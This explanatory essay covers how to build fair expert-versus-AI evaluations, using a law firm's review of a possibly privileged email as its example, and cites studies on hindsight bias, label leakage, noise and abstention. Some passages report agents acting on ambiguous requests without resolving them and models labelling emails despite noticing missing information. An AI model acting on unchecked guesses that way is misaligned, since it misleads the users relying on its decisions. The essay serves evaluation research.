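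Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks. Only about half of the benchmark articles gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

They recommend that if a task also depends on something the benchmark isn't supposed to measure, researchers should test that separately and account for it. In document review, a test of legal skill also depends on knowledge of the case, so the firm should vary that knowledge deliberately. It should also draw the emails at random, because lawyers asked to suggest test emails will remember the ones like Dana's and forget the hundreds of easy ones.

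### Recording what the labeller knew

Two partners who know the case make the reference labels, and neither takes part in the test. For each email, they write down their decision, any outside fact they used, and where and when they learned it. For most emails the note will be "text alone". For Dana's email it might be "privileged; in-house counsel (staff directory); gave advice by phone (manager told me, 9 March)". The firm can use these notes to count the labels that depend on outside facts and identify which of those facts aren't in any file.

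The dates help guard against hindsight. Suppose a judge rules in June that Dana's advice on the customs inquiry was privileged. A partner who labels the email in July will find the answer obvious, but a careful reviewer in March might reasonably have read the email as a business instruction. That reviewer would look careless if judged against the July label.

The size of this effect depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people rated the actual outcome about 61% likely under hindsight instructions and 50% likely under foresight instructions. Those who started with hindsight instructions lowered their ratings from 59% to 49% when they switched to foresight instructions, so telling labellers to decide as of a fixed date may remove much of the bias. People's memory of what they expected is less trustworthy.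 In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, the reverse of the usual bias, but their recollection of their own earlier expectations still moved toward what had happened. Partners should therefore write their notes as they label rather than reconstruct them months later.

The firm could also measure the bias directly by giving some labellers the judge's ruling and withholding it from others. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, giving groups of doctors one case history with three endings: a suicide, a homicide, or no incident.

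Hindsight can also enter through the test file if it includes material written after the decision. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, studied chest X-rays whose labels came from the radiologists' written reports. A model given one X-ray image reached an AUC of 0.643, while one given the report text reached 0.979. The second model's AUC stayed above 0.973 after the researchers removed the names of the conditions and their synonyms. That model was mostly recovering the label from the text that had produced it. In a law firm, a list of withheld emails drawn up after the review would similarly reveal the reviewers' decisions, so the test file should include only what was available when the decision was made.

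A cut-off date doesn't remove every effect of hindsight. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) turned about 300,000 hospital discharge summaries into tables that separate examinations on admission from those on discharge, so researchers can drop findings that came after the diagnosis. But doctors wrote those summaries at the end of the stay, and filtering can't restore the rival explanations, distracting observations and doubts they may have left out.

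### Four cells

The test itself has four parts, or cells. The expert and the model each decide the emails twice, once from the email alone and once with the full file. These are invented results:

| | Email alone | Email and full file |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87% | 95% |
| Model | 86% | 92% |

The model's two cells are easy to fill because it can start each run with no memory of the last. The expert's are harder because a lawyer who has worked on the case can't forget who Dana is, so the expert has to be an equally experienced lawyer from outside the case. The file should include the partners' notes on facts not recorded elsewhere, or the expert and the model will both lack those facts. The firm could add the case team's own score as a fifth figure, to see how much the team knows that isn't in the file.

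The order of the conditions is also a problem. In the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, some radiologists received the AI's predictions when they looked at the same patients a second time. Martin (2026) points out in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that this design combines the effect of the AI with the effect of looking twice.

Leaving weeks between sessions helps less with documents than with X-rays, because a lawyer who learns Dana's job from one email knows it when reading the others. The firm can have each lawyer finish all the emails before opening the file, and have a few lawyers read the emails twice without the file. If those few improve by one point, a second reading alone adds about one point. With enough lawyers, randomly assigning each one to work with or without the file gives a cleaner comparison.

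The AI in the radiology experiment never received the clinical history, so the table still has a gap. We can't tell how much the history would have helped the AI.

### Why the gap splits in two ways

A quick comparison between a firm's expert, who has the file, and a model that has only the email would show a gap of 9 points (95 − 86). It would not show how much of that gap comes from context and how much from skill.

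Giving the file to a model that had only the email raises its accuracy from 86% to 92%, so context accounts for 6 points. Replacing the model with the expert, who also has the file, then adds 3 points for skill. In the other order, replacing the model with the expert while both have only the email adds 1 point for skill, and then giving the expert the file adds 8 points for context. Both calculations are correct, and each totals 9 points.

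They differ because the file is worth more to the expert than to the model:

> (95 − 87) − (92 − 86) = 8 − 6 = 2 points

Those 2 points depend on having both the file and the skill to use it. A model with the file might find Dana's title but miss the memo about Dana's move to sales, while the expert reads both. Without the file, the expert can't show this skill. The document-only ceiling, 88% in the earlier example, also narrows the gap between the scores in the left-hand column.

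A patient's history can also help weaker readers more than stronger ones. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a chest X-ray that three general models read as pneumonia or COVID-19, while the developer's specialist radiology model identified spreading cancer from the image alone. Given the patient's history, two of the three general models got it right, because the history made up for what they had missed in the image. The developer chose the example, so it shows only that this can happen.

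Few people need the average of the two orders, which is 7 points for context and 2 for skill. A firm deciding whether to connect the model to its files needs the model's gain from context, which is 6 points. A firm deciding whether to brief outside lawyers fully needs the lawyers' gain, which is 8. If the choice is between a lawyer and a model that will both have the file, the relevant difference is 3. Anyone who publishes such a test should report all four cells so that readers can calculate the difference they need.

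They should also report the uncertainty. Suppose that, when both see only the email, the expert alone is right on 30 emails and the model alone is right on 20. The 1-point gap then has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If those counts are 50 and 20 when both also see the file, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points and probably isn't due to chance. These standard errors account only for which emails were chosen. A second expert might score 91%, so the firm needs to test several experts.

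### What each comparison can show

A matched-input comparison uses entries from a single column of the table. When experts and models both get only the email, it measures skill on a reduced task, and a good result may be weak evidence of skill at the real job. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) used a test in which 171 neuroscientists had tried to tell real study summaries from copies with altered results. The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time. GPT-2, a tiny model by later standards, scored 63.5% after further training on neuroscience papers, by picking the version with more predictable wording. The comparison was fair, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 understood neuroscience as well as the experts did.

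A fair comparison gives experts and models the same time and tools as well as the same documents. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, gave human experts the same computing and time budgets as the models and the same AI coding assistant. It also paid the experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. But at least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If two experts' scores vary independently around the same average in a bell curve, the better score is expected to be about 0.56 standard deviations above that average. A model given only one attempt would therefore be compared with the experts' luck as well as their skill.

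Most published baselines lack the detail needed to check any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, and any important difference between the test they took and the model's. Legal and medical tests would benefit from the same rule.

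A comparison under working conditions gives each side whatever it would normally have. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Doctorina, a product that questions patients and suggests diagnoses, with unaided physicians on 150 synthetic cases. The paper acknowledges that this design estimates the effect of the complete product. Any difference could come from the model, the questioning, or the physicians' lack of help.

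| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and model, email alone | Who reads better without knowing the case | Who would decide better in practice |
| Expert and model, full file | Who makes better use of the same information | What the case team knows beyond the file |
| One reader, with and without the file | What the file is worth to that reader | What it is worth to anyone else |
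| Lawyer and software as they normally work | Which arrangement gives better decisions | Why it does |

Vals AI's lawyer baselines, for example, belong in one of the first two rows, depending on how much of the relevant context the instructions contained. A firm buying software should care most about the last row, while a developer trying to improve it needs the other rows.

### Sorting the disagreements

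The four cells give totals, but they don't tell the firm which emails need a staff directory and which need a better model. To find out, the firm can go back to individual decisions:

1. Collect every email on which the model or the expert differed from the reference label, plus a random sample of those on which everyone agreed.
2. Ask a senior lawyer who has the file, and who made none of the earlier decisions, to decide each one again without knowing who gave which answer.
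3. Have that lawyer write down the fact or rule that decided it.
4. Add only that fact or rule to the model's input and run the model again.

If telling the model that Dana is a lawyer corrects its answer, the cause was a missing fact. If the model needed the team's rule about second-hand legal advice, the cause was a missing convention. If it is still wrong when given both the fact and the rule, it has made an error of skill. If the senior lawyer finds both answers defensible, or the labelling partners reverse themselves on a second reading, the cause is probably reviewer noise.

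In the X-ray case, the added history corrected two models, which suggests they had lacked a fact, but another model was right without it. So the firm should also check how the outside lawyers judged the email alone. If most of them were right, and their notes cite something in the text, the model lacked skill and the extra fact only made up for that. The firm should also check the emails on which the expert and the model agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

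Suppose the senior lawyer sorts the 140 errors the model made with only the email into 48 missing facts, 18 missing conventions, 50 errors of skill and 24 cases of noise. Supplying the facts and conventions should fix 66 errors and leave 74. But the model made 80 errors with the full file, so at least 6 are new, and something in the file probably misled it. The 6-point gain from context shows only the net effect of errors fixed and errors added. The 18 missing conventions may be the easiest to fix, since one sentence in the protocol could cover all of them.

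### Measuring noise in people and models

To measure noise, the firm has to repeat decisions using the same information. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays twice, at least three weeks apart, with no patient details either time. If they had received the patients' histories before the second round, nobody could have told whether a label changed because of noise or because of the new information.

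Experts get tired of repetitive work, as teaching experts told Szymanski and colleagues, so the firm should have its expert judge a sample of emails twice. Suppose the expert rereads 100 emails with the file and changes 6 decisions. If each reading has the same independent chance e of a slip, the two readings differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 6% gives a slip rate of about 3%. Roughly 3 of the expert's 5 points of error would then be slips, and a second reader could catch many of them. With only 100 emails, though, the true rate of changes could be from about 2% to 13%. Repeats also can't reveal a mistake the expert makes every time.

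Agreement between experts is another useful baseline. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares a model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. METR's adjustment for noise does something similar.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), eight models diagnosed 400 real cases written in six styles of patient speech. The effect of style was no larger than the models' random variation. Without measuring that variation, the researchers might have mistaken chance differences for an effect. A firm should likewise run its model several times before attributing a small improvement to the file.

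Noise is especially misleading when a firm asks which of its lawyers gain most from help. A lawyer who has a bad day without the file will seem both less able and more helped by the file. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, avoided this problem by measuring ability on one set of patients and improvement on another. They found that a radiologist's error rate without AI poorly predicted how much the AI would help.

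### Allowing "cannot be decided from this"

The test should let a reader who has only the Dana email answer that it doesn't contain enough information. Most tests force a choice, which rewards guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 tasks that computer-using agents completed successfully although the request was ambiguous. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item without establishing which one the user meant.

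Once the option is added, a model could choose it every time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each task two versions, one that is safe to carry out and one with a single change that makes it wrong to proceed. A model scores only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always declining both earn zero. A model that ignores the content and acts with probability p succeeds on both with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. For the Dana email, the other version might begin "Dana in Legal says the export rules mean we should hold the shipment", which a reader can reasonably label privileged.

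Test builders also need to check that the information is missing. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations. An audit of 33 of the shortened prompts found that 14 were still answerable. Scores also depended on the grader. AI graders judged that the models had handled the missing information properly in 66% to 84% of 50 answers, while two independent clinicians gave figures of 52% and 70%.

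An answer of "cannot be decided" should also come with a reason. *AbstentionBench* (2025) separates questions that more context would answer from those that nobody can answer. Dana's job is in the directory, so the right response is to look it up. If Dana and the manager have both forgotten what they said on the phone, no search will help, and a lawyer has to make a judgment. Evaluators should also record whether the model detected the gap, as *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) does. A model that writes "Dana's role is unclear" and labels the email anyway has a different fault from one that never detected the gap.

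How much credit a model should get for declining depends on how much work it takes to find the answer. Suppose again that missing a privileged email loses 10 units and flagging one needlessly loses 1. Flagging a Dana-type email, which has a 40% chance of being privileged, loses 0.6 units on average. If looking up the answer uses 0.2 units, declining is better and saves 120 units over 300 such emails. If it takes a phone call that uses 2 units, the model should flag the email instead.

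### Scoring the request

A model that declines should say what it needs. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score this with precision and recall, applied to questions:

- question precision = questions that target a missing fact ÷ all questions asked
- question recall = missing facts that the questions uncover ÷ all missing facts

The combined score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the missing facts are Dana's job and the reason for the hold, and a model asks about Dana's job, the customer's name and the delivery date. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and the combined score is 0.4. Asking fifty questions to try to cover everything would make precision very low.

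Trinh and colleagues took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. They kept a task only if models nearly always failed without the information and at least one model usually succeeded with it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time with all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. The study covers both of the model's conditions in the comparison, with and without the information, and adds a third in which the model can ask for it. The study didn't test human experts, so it doesn't show how many of the gaps a good programmer would have noticed.

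Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where simulated users left some requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of such cases on information tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents phrase their questions well but often don't recognize when they need to ask. Whether a model asks when it needs to therefore deserves more attention than how it words the question.

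The source of the answers also affects the score. A model played the user in *PersonaCUABench*, and 9% of its answers contradicted the task. Those cases scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others, so the agents lost marks for the simulated user's mistakes. A law firm can avoid this by having a person answer only from the partners' labelling notes and reply "not known" to everything else.
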